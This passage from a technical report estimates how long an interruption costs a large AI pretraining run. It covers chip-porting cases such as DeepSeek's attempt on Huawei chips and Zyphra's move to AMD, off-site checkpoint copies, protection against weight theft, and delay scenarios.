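*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether this mismatch alone can ruin a run. Researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights twice, once with ordinary generation software and once with software whose probabilities exactly matched those used in training. The ordinary run improved at first, but after 280 updates its average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run reached a reward of 0.753 and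 a test score of 0.534.

In a longer experiment with a 1.7-billion-weight model, the matched version kept a reward of around 0.93, while the reward of one ordinary version eventually fell almost to zero. The mismatch was small on average, but for a few tokens one probability was nearly 2.7 times the other. A common measure of how far each update moved the model looked normal for the first 700 updates, although the reward was already falling. Engineers therefore need to compare the two sets of probabilities directly.

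These experiments changed the software, not the chips. The best evidence on the effect of the chip comes from ByteDance. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that four runs with a 14-billion-weight model collapsed on Nvidia L20 GPUs, and that the usual fixes didn't help. According to Lu's summary, the average mismatch was 0.0005 to 0.001 on H20 GPUs, 0.001 to 0.01 on L20s, and 0.01 to 1 on A100s. A run that had collapsed on L20s could become stable as soon as it resumed from a checkpoint on H20s.

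A change of chip can help or hurt training. The ByteDance researchers have since revised their post to limit its claims to the runs that support them, so the ranking of GPUs may not hold for other models or software. Lu notes that turning off one attention optimization greatly reduced the mismatch on A100s, which suggests software caused much of it.

One remedy, which Jiang (2026) proposes in *IsoExec*, is to run generation and training through the same code. Exact agreement can cause a large slowdown, which Lu puts at about 2.4 times in one implementation. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends another remedy, using FP16 instead of BF16. FP16 has 11 significant binary digits and BF16 has eight, so each rounding error is about eight times smaller. But on a chip like the MI250, FP16 would bring back the problem of tiny numbers turning into zero.

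Other methods correct for the mismatch without removing it. One ignores a token if the probability the training software gives it is less than half, or more than five times, the probability the generation software gives it. Researchers disagree about how well such corrections work. The zero-mismatch study found a combination of corrections that closely tracked its matched run. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* argues that corrections can't solve the whole problem, because training still improves the model as the training software calculates it, while users get the model as the generation software calculates it.

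After a cutoff, a developer might want to train on TPUs and generate answers on whatever GPUs it can find. Generation doesn't need one large cluster, since each copy of the model can work separately. But the two kinds of chip would use different kernels and different matrix units, so their results wouldn't match exactly even with shared code. Using the same kind of chip for both would be safer, even if generation were slower. If the developer has to mix chips, it can measure the mismatch on the first day. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the part of the mismatch caused by arithmetic stays roughly constant during training, so an early measurement should remain useful.

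## How long have developers taken to change chips?

No developer seems to have published how long it took to move a frontier run to a different kind of chip. The nearest cases are mostly companies that trained a new model on unfamiliar hardware. Zyphra, a small American developer, reached stable training about two weeks after its AMD cluster arrived. The Chinese company iFlytek reported three months of added development time. DeepSeek gave up on Huawei's chips in 2025 and went back to Nvidia's. An emergency port to chips the developer has never trained on would probably take one to three months, but that is a guess from these few cases.

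| Developer | Change | Size | Time | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R2) | Nvidia to Huawei, then back | Not public | Launch at least 2.5 months late | Three anonymous sources |
| iFlytek | Huawei instead of Nvidia | Not public | About 3 months longer | The company's chairman |
| Huawei and partners (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | Later training stage on Huawei chips | 1.6 trillion weights, at least 1,000 chips | Not given | A city government |
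| Zyphra (ZAYA1) | Nvidia-based software to AMD | 8.3 billion weights | About 2 weeks, after earlier preparation | AMD |
| Meta | Nvidia to AMD | Tens of thousands of GPUs across many small jobs | Not given | The company's engineers |

### DeepSeek's failed move to Huawei

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek then had persistent technical problems training its next model, R2, on Ascend chips, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in Olcott and Wu's Financial Times article *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (2025). Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team still couldn't complete a successful training run with them on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek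 returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

R2 had been due in May and still wasn't out when the Financial Times published its article on August 14, so it was at least two and a half months late. The chip problems were the main reason, but KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) adds that preparing labeled data also took longer than planned. The attempt to use Ascend chips began after R1's release, so it can't have lasted much more than seven months. The exact dates of the attempt and the size of the failed runs don't seem to be public.

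A summary of the article on SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum, lists poor stability, slower connections between chips, and worse software as weaknesses of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI also found that Nvidia's own links are more than ten times as fast as the standard ones used with the Ascend 910C. Huawei has since built a faster network, but it reaches less than half the speed of Nvidia's and has weaker support in common training frameworks.

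Many news sites repeated the R2 story, but they mostly relied on the same Financial Times article, so they add little confirmation.

DeepSeek kept working with Huawei. A week after the article appeared, the company released V3.1, which *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) described as optimized for Chinese chips. Better evidence about training came in June 2026, when *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Huawei and three research institutes had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training follows pretraining and teaches a model to follow instructions and perform specific tasks. The team updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's weights, 80% as many as the reference run's model has.

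DeepSeek had probably pretrained V4-Pro on Nvidia GPUs, since it had used Ascend chips mainly for inference. If so, this is the largest reported case of continuing a model's training on another company's chips. However, the cluster may have been only a twentieth the size of the reference run's, and post-training usually needs far less computation than pretraining. The claim comes from a social media post by the Shenzhen government, and Feng's article doesn't report how long the work took or compare the result with DeepSeek's own version.

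DeepSeek now seems to be preparing to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. On September 30, 2026, it released Ascend versions of several of its main software libraries, including DeepEP, its communication library for mixture-of-experts models (Shan and Patel, 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*). DeepSeek's chief executive told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report that DeepSeek would train its next major model on Ascend chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the newer Ascend 950 as the main chip.

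If DeepSeek follows that plan, it will have taken about two years to get from its first attempt to training a flagship model on Huawei hardware. The port itself should take far less time, but DeepSeek kept releasing models in the meantime and had to wait for better chips. Shan and Patel already consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. V5's training run will test that view.

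### iFlytek's three months

In October 2019, the United States barred iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition, from buying advanced American chips. Its situation therefore resembles a permanent cutoff, except that it has had years to adapt. According to *Tech war*, Jiang's 2025 report in the South China Morning Post, iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said that using Chinese chips could add three months to developing a model. Liu said the company needed more computing power than it would have needed with Nvidia's chips and their mature software.

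It isn't clear whether he meant a one-time delay or three extra months for every model. He also had a reason to make the delay sound manageable, since he presented the use of domestic chips as an advantage of his company. In April 2025, iFlytek claimed that its X1 reasoning model, trained entirely on Huawei hardware, matched the overall performance of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 (The Star, *No need for Nvidia*, 2025).

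iFlytek and Huawei began working on X1 together in June 2024, according to tech360.tv (2025). iFlytek said that Huawei's Ascend 910B was 20% as efficient as Nvidia's chips at training reasoning models at the end of that year, and nearly 80% as efficient by April 2025. Liu said it rose from 25% to 73% of the efficiency of Nvidia's A800, an older chip made for the Chinese market. By either account, Huawei's chips were still far less efficient than Nvidia's after about six months of joint work, but improved a great deal over the next few months.

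If these percentages describe the speed of each chip, the reference run's remaining 37 days would become 185 days on 20,000 chips at 20% of the old speed, or 46 days at 80%. To finish in 37 days at 20%, the developer would need 100,000 chips.

The developer wouldn't have to wait for full speed before it resumed. If the speed rose steadily from 20% to 80% over four months, and the run trained throughout, the work done after t days would be

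0.2t + 0.0025t² days of training at the old speed.

This reaches 37 after about 88 days, so the run would finish 51 days later than on the old cluster. The example leaves out the six months before the improvement began, and a developer that also needed those months would lose far more time.

iFlytek has stayed with domestic chips. In September 2025, Caixin Global (2025) reported that it was putting 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million) into leasing Chinese computing power.

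### Faster moves to AMD

The fastest dated case is Zyphra's. IBM (2025), which hosted the cluster, says the first AMD MI300X machines became available to Zyphra in early September 2025. Zyphra reached stable training in about two weeks, according to an AMD customer story. AMD (2025) announced the finished base model, ZAYA1, on November 24, less than three months after the first machines became available.

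The two weeks cover only part of the porting time. Before the full cluster arrived, Zyphra's engineers built and tested their software on several machines lent by IBM and AMD. How long that preparation took doesn't seem to be public. AMD also had an interest in publicizing a quick result.

*Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Zyphra adapted Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, for AMD. The engineers translated one of Nvidia's kernels, but the translated version ran too slowly, so they wrote their own. They also wrote new kernels for their optimizer.

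Data also moves differently between the GPUs in a machine. On Nvidia's machines, two GPUs can exchange data at full speed even if the other six aren't involved. On the MI300X, each pair of GPUs shares a link of 64 gigabytes a second, and a GPU gets its full speed only by using all seven links at once:

7 × 64 = 448 gigabytes a second.

If a layout splits each layer between just two GPUs, they can use only one of those seven links. Zyphra therefore generally aimed to divide work this way across all eight GPUs in a machine or not at all. A developer who moves a half-trained model to these machines might have to change its layout for the same reason.

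Some problems took longer to appear. ZAYA1's loss jumped about once a week until the engineers traced this to a single GPU that was silently corrupting data. A fault like this would be especially confusing after an emergency port, because engineers would also suspect their new kernels. They might need several weeks of training to find the cause.

ZAYA1 was also much smaller than the reference run. It has 760 million active weights and trained on about 12 trillion tokens, so the reference run needs about 1,100 times as much computation.

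Meta has moved much more work to AMD. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes training on tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X GPUs. Across ten production recommendation models, which choose the posts and ads users see, the MI350X averaged 101% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, ranging from 82% to 130%. Each job typically used 8 to 128 GPUs. Meta has also trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350X GPUs, but the paper leaves the details for later.

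The paper gives no start and end dates for the move, but it describes the work that remained once the code ran. AMD's communication library was at first half as fast as Nvidia's, and engineers brought it to within 10% to 15% of Nvidia's speed. All their changes together made training up to 1.5 times as fast as the directly ported version. If the reference run stayed at the slower speed, its remaining 37 days would become about 56.

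An interrupted run couldn't use all of Meta's improvements. Some came from processing more examples at once in the MI350X's larger memory, which could change the global batch. Faster kernels would be safer because they don't have to change what the model learns from each update.

AI agents did much of the kernel work. One attention kernel was slow because many threads were adding to the same numbers in memory. An agent rewrote it so that each group of threads added up its own results first, which cut its time from 32 to 14 milliseconds and made the whole model train 25% faster. Zhang and colleagues report that using agents this way worked on more than 80% of the dozens of kernels they tried and cut development time by about a factor of ten. The engineers still had to handle the remaining kernels and hardware faults. Training jobs failed more often at first, but the failure rate has since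 more than halved from its peak.

### TPUs and Trainium

There seems to be no dated public account of a large run moving from GPUs to TPUs or Trainium. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a much smaller move, repeating a short fine-tuning job from an Nvidia L4 GPU on a single TPU. The loss curves nearly matched, and with TorchTPU the job took 1.98 hours instead of 3.68. The L4 is a modest GPU, and the job was too small to involve the difficulties of a large cluster.

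The lack of dated cases doesn't mean these chips are harder to use. Google has trained its own frontier models on TPUs for years, and Anthropic uses Trainium on a large scale, which shows that the chips can do the work. But both companies have had time to build their software around the hardware, so we can infer little from their experience about how fast a newcomer could adopt the chips.

### How an emergency would differ

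Nearly all of these developers were starting or repeating a job of their choice, whereas an interrupted developer has to continue a particular model. Zyphra chose the dimensions of ZAYA1 partly to suit AMD's hardware, which a developer interrupted on day 50 can't do. But the interrupted developer knows that its model works and, if it kept the old logs, what the loss should look like. When a new model fails to train on a new chip, as R2 did, it can be hard to tell whether the model or the chip is at fault.

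A cutoff would also make the port the company's most urgent task. Meta could move its models gradually to save money and avoid depending on one supplier. In an emergency, many engineers and agents could work on different kernels at once. They would have less success speeding up fixes for problems that appear only after days of training on the full cluster. R2 was presumably a high priority for DeepSeek, and Huawei's engineers were in DeepSeek's office, but the training failed.

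DeepSeek's failure may be a poor guide to TPUs, Trainium or AMD GPUs, which have better records in training. The two AMD cases may make changing chips look easier than it is, because companies like to publish successful moves, while a failed one may become known only if someone talks to a reporter. Other developers may have tried AMD's chips and stopped without announcing it.

The estimate of one to three months runs from when the developer gets a few of the new chips to when they train correctly at close to the old speed. The lower end is Zyphra's two weeks plus about two more for the preparation it did beforehand. The upper end is iFlytek's three months. Better software and agents have probably made ports faster since 2025, but the reference run is far larger than ZAYA1, so assuming less than a month seems unwise. A developer whose software already trains well on the new chips might need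 only about two weeks. With immature chips, the port could take much longer or fail.

DeepSeek could return to Nvidia because it still had Nvidia chips. A developer that had lost its only cluster wouldn't have that option, so it would be sensible to keep looking for the old kind of chip during the port.

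## How far can preparation shorten the interruption?

A developer that copies its checkpoint to a second provider every day and keeps its software working on several kinds of chip could save weeks or months after a cutoff. For the reference run, the copies would cost about $600 a day, compared with $960,000 a day for the cluster. An idle second cluster would remove the wait for machines, which can be the longest delay, but it would double the rent. Advance notice can help as much as any of these measures, since a developer with 90 days' warning could finish the run before the cutoff.

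| Measure | Delay it removes | Rough cost for the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| Daily off-site checkpoint | Nearly 50 days of repeated training, if the provider blocks storage | $600 a day |
| Training data with a second provider | Collecting and preparing 50 trillion tokens again | $4,000 a month |
| Software maintained for a second kind of chip | Two weeks to two and a half months of porting | A team of engineers, plus $11,500 per day of testing |
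| Idle standby cluster | The wait for machines, and bring-up | $29 million a month |
| Rehearsed restart | Part of the three to ten days needed to reach full speed | $11,500 a day |
| 90 days' notice | All of it, if the run can finish in time | Depends on the contract |

These costs use the rent and transfer prices from earlier sections and assume a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month. The time savings are estimates.

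### Copies with a second provider

Sending one 28-terabyte checkpoint a day requires an average speed of

28 × 10¹² × 8 / 86,400 = 2.6 billion bits a second.

At 70% efficiency, the transfer needs a line of about 3.7 gigabits per second. At Google's rate for private connections, it costs about $520 a day. Storing the three latest checkpoints adds about $56.

A faster line is still worth having, because the developer can use a copy of a checkpoint only once all of it has arrived. The average age of the newest complete copy is the transfer time plus half the interval between copies. With one copy a day, that is 36 hours if the transfer takes all day and about 13 hours over a 100-gigabit line. The faster line would also let the developer send a copy every hour, which would cut the average age to less than an hour and a half. This would cost about $12,500 a day, or 1.3% of the cluster's rent.

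Ant Group built a tool called Babel to copy checkpoints and data between its clusters. According to *Every FLOP Counts*, just listing 190 million files took more than six hours, which engineers cut to about ten minutes by doing it in parallel. Babel also checks a 100-gigabyte file in about three seconds by sampling parts of it, which is much faster than reading the whole file but could miss damage in the parts it skips. A developer might sample the daily copies and fully check one copy a week.

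The training data is easier to protect because it hardly changes during the run. The developer sends up to 200 terabytes once and then pays for storage. It also has to keep its code, settings, logs and encryption keys outside the first provider's control. All of this is best stored with a provider that could also supply a cluster, because the files would already be there when training resumes.

### The risk of theft

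Every extra copy of the checkpoint gives thieves another target. They don't need the whole checkpoint, because the 4-terabyte working copy of the weights is enough to run the model.

The developer can reduce this risk by encrypting each checkpoint before it leaves the cluster and keeping the key away from both providers. A thief who got into the second provider's storage would then have only unreadable files. The developer can also require two people to approve any use of the key, bar the program that uploads checkpoints from reading or deleting them, and delete old copies.

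Some security plans limit how quickly data can leave a cluster, so that staff have time to notice a theft. A fast backup line can weaken this defense, because a thief could copy the weights over a 100-gigabit line in 8 minutes. The developer should therefore set up the backup line so that it reaches only the backup storage.

Encryption protects a stored file better than a model in use, because accelerators normally need the decrypted weights to train. An encrypted copy in storage is therefore a smaller risk than a second cluster already running the model.

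### Software for several kinds of chip

Anthropic says in its IPO prospectus that it has built a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which work runs on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The company says this software lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier. It also says the software took "years of significant investment to build", so a developer couldn't build something similar in the weeks after a cutoff.

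Apple has published much more detail about its system, AXLearn. In *AXLearn*, Lee, Lan and colleagues (2025) say that Apple can't rely on one chip vendor because any of them can run short or raise prices. Work on AXLearn began in late 2021, and the same code now trains models on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. Engineers describe the model once, and a separate set of rules determines how to divide the work and save memory on each kind of chip. The software automatically picks an attention kernel that suits the chip, and it can save checkpoints to Amazon's or Google's storage.

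Developers still need specialists. Lee and colleagues say that getting the best speed from each chip takes custom kernels, which engineers have to maintain as the hardware changes. General software can also be slower. On 512 H100 GPUs, AXLearn took 9.2 seconds per update for a 70-billion-weight model, while Nvidia's Megatron-LM took 7.8. At that ratio, the 87-day reference run would take 103 days, so the developer would lose 16 days on every run to prepare for a cutoff that might never happen. But the slowdown was only 5% with a mixture-of-experts model on Blackwell GPUs, and AXLearn was faster than Megatron-LM with a 7-billion-weight model.

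Supporting several types of chip can also save money when nothing goes wrong. Ant Group estimated that cheaper accelerators cut the cost of training on a trillion tokens by 20%, from 6.35 million yuan to 5.08 million.

Software soon stops working on the spare chips if nobody tests it there. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a study of running trained models on Huawei chips, recommends testing every software update on the target hardware and comparing the results with a trusted version. Many of the hardest bugs it describes produced wrong numbers without crashing. Testing for one day a week on the 240 accelerators needed for the reference run would cost about $11,500 a week for the chips, and the engineers would probably cost more.

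### Can a prepared run change chips midway?

Software that assigns many jobs to different kinds of chips can't necessarily move one large pretraining run from one kind to another. Copies of a finished model can answer users' questions separately on different chips, but a pretraining run is a single job. To move it, the developer needs thousands of connected chips of the new kind, and kernels written for training as well as for running the model.

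Ant Group's Ling-Plus, which trained on five kinds of accelerator, is still the better evidence on changing chips midway. Neither Forlini nor Lee and colleagues describe a run that did so.

AXLearn should still make such a move much easier, since the model code and checkpoint system already work on all three kinds of chip. Engineers would have to check what else the rules for the new chip change. One example in the paper, for TPU v5e chips, also switches training to 8-bit arithmetic, which may be fine for a new model but would be risky for a half-trained one.

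The developer may also need a bigger cluster. The table shows how many chips would match 20,000 H100s, based on Lee and colleagues' speeds for the 70-billion-weight model.

| Chip | Chips in the test | Tokens per second per chip | Chips needed to match 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 512 | 891 | 20,000 |
| Google TPU v5p | 512 | 703 | 25,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,024 | 365 | 49,000 |

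Newer chips and kernels will have changed these ratios, and the reference model's experts could change them further. But a developer that plans to fall back on Trainium2 shouldn't assume 20,000 chips will be enough.

### Standby clusters

Keeping 20,000 accelerators idle for the whole 87-day run would cost about $84 million. If there is a 1% chance of a cutoff, and the standby cluster would save five months in that case, the expected saving is a day and a half. The developer would therefore pay about $56 million for each expected day saved. The real price may be higher. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX's June terms with Anthropic were $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is about $3,850 a month per GPU, or $77 million a month for 20,000.

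A smaller standby cluster could be better value. With a quarter of the accelerators, the run would finish its last 37 days of work in 148 days, about as long as a five-month wait for a new cluster.

Keeping the second cluster busy makes more sense than leaving it idle. AXLearn runs low-priority jobs on its spare machines and takes them back when something breaks. Those spares are in the same cluster, so a cutoff would remove them too, but a developer could run experiments on a second provider's cluster and stop them after a cutoff to resume the big run there. This costs little extra rent, though it delays the other work. The second cluster also has to be large enough and have a fast enough interconnect, and machines rented to answer users' questions may not be suitable.

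Anthropic is also arranging its own data centers, partly because Amazon, Google and Microsoft both supply it and compete with it. Forlini reports that Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases. Outside partners will still manage the buildings, so the move reduces Anthropic's dependence on other companies but doesn't end it.

### Splitting the run between sites

A developer could instead train at several sites from the beginning, so that losing one only slows the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google method that divides the accelerators into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model on different text. A central program regularly collects part of the weights from the learners, combines their changes and sends the result back, without waiting for any learner that has stopped responding.

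If the reference run were split into four equal learners, each with a different provider, losing one would leave three-quarters of the accelerators. The run could continue without a new cluster, but its remaining 37 days would become about 49. This would work only if the central program and its copy of the weights survived the cutoff.

Google's team tested models with up to 9 billion weights, and they scored about as well as models trained normally. The team also combined two generations of TPU in one run, even though the slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest. Nobody seems to have published a test near the size of the reference run, where the network could be a problem. In Google's tests, each learner sent about a twenty-fourth of its weights at every update. Sending the same fraction of 2 trillion weights, at 2 bytes each, every ten seconds would take 133 gigabits a second from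 each site. The developer would need more than one of the fast links between clouds, or would have to combine the learners' changes less often.

Results with more varied machines are less encouraging. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a small run across three different supercomputers. Sites left the run four times, and the system lost or repeated no training text. But the model ended with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training in one place. A frontier developer wouldn't accept that loss of quality to protect against an interruption.

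Splitting the run also makes theft easier, since every provider would have the weights in use on its machines.

### Rehearsing the restart

A developer can't be sure its off-site copy works until it has tried to resume training from it. In a rehearsal, engineers load the copy on a small cluster at the second provider, again of about 240 accelerators, then rerun some updates and compare the results with the old logs. This would reveal missing keys, incomplete files and software that works only at the first provider.

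A rehearsal should compare results with the original run as well as check that the program runs. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, the same fine-tuning job ran on four TPU chips with its settings unchanged. It finished without an error but reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 86.5% on the original GPU. The gap was already visible after 500 updates, when the TPU run scored 54.3% and the GPU run 73.1%, but nobody had asked the coding agent to compare them. Because the fault appeared when the job used several chips, engineers should rehearse with the same kind of multi-chip setup they plan to use.

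Google's team tests its recovery method by simulating more than a million chips, using only about a thousand real ones, and removing simulated chips at random to see how training responds. This is cheap, but it won't reveal a badly seated cable or an overloaded storage system. To find those problems, the developer would have to rent the full cluster at almost $1 million a day, and one might not be available during a shortage.

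### Notice as preparation time

If the reference run's provider gave 90 days' notice on day 50, the developer could finish the remaining 37 days of training with 53 days to spare. Even if the notice arrived on the first day, the run would finish with three days left. A longer run might not finish in time, but the developer could prepare the move, including any port to new chips, while training continued.

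Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX have a 90-day notice period. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported from a SpaceX filing that either side could end the deal with that much notice. The companies have since expanded it. According to Anthropic's October prospectus, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, neither side can cancel during initial periods ending in January and March 2027, but after that either can with 90 days' written notice. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, gives the total as up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic could still lose some of these machines as early as April 2027.

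Elon Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. The clause also gives SpaceX bargaining power. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if computing power became scarce, SpaceX could give notice and then offer a new contract at two to three times the price. Musk replied that the clause carries a risk for SpaceX too, since it would earn less if computing power became cheap (凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026)). A developer with its files stored elsewhere and software that runs on other chips could more easily refuse such an offer.

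The 90 days apply when one side decides to end the agreement. It is unclear from the reported terms whether SpaceX can suspend service sooner for a security problem, an unpaid bill or a government order, as many cloud contracts allow. After an immediate suspension, the developer could rely only on preparations it had already made. If a government order covered every provider the developer could use, the copies would preserve its work, but it would have nowhere to continue the run.

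## How many weeks or months does a cutoff cost in total?

A cutoff on day 50 would probably delay the reference run by one day to three weeks if the developer has an off-site copy and a second cluster with the same chip. Without a second cluster, the middle estimates range from about ten weeks to five and a half months. Most of that time is spent getting a working cluster or porting the software to a different chip.

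### Adding up the steps

The developer can recover its files, look for a cluster and port its software at the same time. The run can't restart until the slowest of these tasks is finished, and the faster ones add nothing to the delay. Loading, tuning and checking come afterwards, because they need the whole cluster. This gives

delay before restart = longest of (recovering files, getting a working cluster, porting) + time lost to loading, tuning and checks.

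The last term counts only lost training time, since the run can make progress between tests.

The developer then has to finish the work that was left at the cutoff and repeat whatever the surviving checkpoint doesn't contain. If "speed" is the new cluster's speed divided by the old one's,

total delay = delay before restart + (work left + work to repeat) / speed − work left.

The reference run had 37 days of work left on day 50. A new cluster of the same speed would also need 37 days for that work, so the total time lost is the delay before restart plus the time needed to repeat work.

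For example, suppose the checkpoint takes nine hours to move, the cluster arrives after 90 days, and bring-up takes another 21. Getting the cluster running is the slowest task, at 111 days. If tuning and checks take up three days of training time and the off-site copy was a day old, the total delay is 115 days. The run finishes on day 202 instead of day 87.

### The inputs

In the table, "measured" means researchers published a timing from a real system. "Reported" means a company or news outlet gave a figure without supporting data. The other figures are assumptions, most based on the evidence in earlier sections.

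| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting the program and loading the checkpoint | Minutes | Minutes | Half an hour | Measured, on smaller runs |
| Moving the checkpoint | 1 hour | 9 hours | 4 days | Assumed line speeds |
| Freeing a standby cluster | None | 1 day | 5 days | Assumed |
| Waiting for a new cluster | 30 days | 90 days | 150 days | Reported |
| Bring-up | 3 days | 21 days | 90 days | Low value assumed, others reported |
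| Porting to a different chip | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | Assumed, from two reported cases |
| Training lost to tuning and checks, same chip | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days | Assumed |
| Training lost to tuning and checks, different chip | 3 days | 7 days | 21 days | Assumed |
| Age of the off-site copy | 1 hour | 1 day | 10 days | Assumed |

The three waiting times are one month for Anthropic to get Colossus 1, three months for Anthropic to get new capacity from Amazon, and five months in the queue for unreserved GPUs in spring 2026. The first two were plans, so the real waits may have been longer.

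These totals are rough estimates, because the lengths of all the steps that take weeks come from reports or assumptions. Only the shortest steps have measured times. Lao and colleagues found that training jobs on 8,192 GPUs took 6.47 minutes on average to restart after an ordinary interruption. Even if a restart on a new cluster took ten times as long, the totals would hardly change.

### Four cases

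In the first case, the developer has an off-site copy and a standby cluster with the same chip. In the second, it has a copy but hasn't arranged a cluster. In the third, it can get only a different kind of chip and hasn't ported its code. In the fourth, it has neither a checkpoint nor a cluster. All four cases assume that the cutoff is abrupt and that the new cluster, once tuned, is as fast as the old one.

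| What the developer has | Low | Middle | High | How the middle figure adds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and standby cluster | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days | 1 to free the cluster, 3 for tuning, 1 repeated |
| Copy, no cluster arranged | 34 days | 115 days | 257 days | 90 waiting, 21 bring-up, 3 tuning, 1 repeated |
| Copy, different chip only | 36 days | 68 days | 121 days | 60 porting, 7 tuning and checks, 1 repeated |
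| No checkpoint, no cluster | 66 days | 164 days | 297 days | 90 waiting, 21 bring-up, 3 tuning, 50 repeated |

The low column assumes everything goes well, and the high column everything goes badly. Either outcome would be very unlikely if the inputs were independent, but some aren't. In a shortage, a developer waits longer for a cluster and is more likely to get a brand-new one that needs a lot of repair.

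Changing chips looks faster than waiting because the third case assumes that a tested cluster of the other chip is ready after 33 days, including bring-up. If the developer had to wait 111 days for that cluster too, its engineers could finish the port in the meantime, and the total would be 119 days, four more than with the original chip. A port therefore delays the run much less when machines are scarce.

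The new chips may also be slower, but at the middle values, changing chips still beats waiting if the new cluster runs at more than about 45% of the old one's speed.

A port can also fail, as DeepSeek's did. Suppose the engineers give up after 90 days and only then start looking for the old kind of chip. With the middle wait, the total delay is 205 days. The delay would have been 115 days if the developer had joined the queue for those chips on the first day. Saving 90 days could justify paying to reserve machines the developer may not need.

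In the fourth case, the low figure assumes that better methods cut the computation for the second attempt by 20%. The developer may also have to collect and prepare its text again, which it can do while it waits for machines. At the middle values, this adds time only if it takes longer than 111 days.

Losing the checkpoint adds 49 days to the middle estimate, and having no cluster adds 110. A developer with a standby cluster but no checkpoint would lose about 54 days, less than half of what a developer with a recent checkpoint but no cluster would lose.

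### Which input matters most

Changing one input from its low to its high value, while the others stay at their middle values, shows how much each total depends on that input. With a standby cluster, the age of the checkpoint copy matters most and can change the total by ten days, compared with six for tuning and five for freeing the cluster. A developer that already has a second cluster should therefore copy its checkpoints more often before spending money on anything else.

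If the developer hasn't arranged a cluster, the time spent waiting for one can change the total by 120 days, and the time spent on bring-up can change it by 87 days. Every other factor has a much smaller effect, even if no checkpoint survives.

If the chip changes, porting time affects the total most. Cutting it from 90 days to 30 saves 57 days rather than 60, because the cluster isn't ready until day 33. The checks afterwards can change the total by 18 days.

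### A smaller or slower cluster

A developer may have to accept fewer accelerators, or slower ones. The table shows what happens to the remaining 37 days.

| Speed compared with the old cluster | Time to finish | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37 days | None |
| 75% | 49 days | 12 days |
| 50% | 74 days | 37 days |
| 25% | 148 days | 111 days |
| 10% | 370 days | 333 days |

Repeating lost work also takes longer on a slower cluster. At a quarter of the original speed, finishing from a ten-day-old checkpoint takes 188 days, including 40 to repeat the ten lost days. Without a checkpoint, it would take 348 days.

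A quarter-size cluster that becomes available early can still reduce the total delay. Suppose one is working after 33 days, but the full cluster won't be ready until day 111. Waiting for the full cluster would delay the run by about 115 days, while finishing on the small one would delay it by about 151. If the developer instead trained on the small cluster until day 111 and then moved to the full one, it would already have done about 19 days' worth of full-cluster work. The total delay would then be about 96 days, or slightly more if the second move went badly.

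### Where AI-assisted engineering could help

AI agents could help most when the developer switches to a different chip. Meta's engineers report developing kernels about ten times as fast with agents. If agents halved the middle estimate of porting time to 30 days, the total delay would fall from 68 days to 41. Porting any faster would not shorten the delay further, because the developer would be waiting for the cluster.

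Agents would make little difference to a developer that has the right software but no machines. Even if they eliminated the three days lost to tuning, the 115-day delay would only fall to 112. They could read hardware logs during bring-up and tell technicians which cables to check, but people still have to reseat the cables and install spare parts. They could also search for capacity and draft contracts, but that helps only if a provider has a cluster to rent.

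Some faults appear only after days or weeks of training, so checking for them takes that long however good the engineers are. Agents can watch for these faults around the clock but still have to wait for them to happen.

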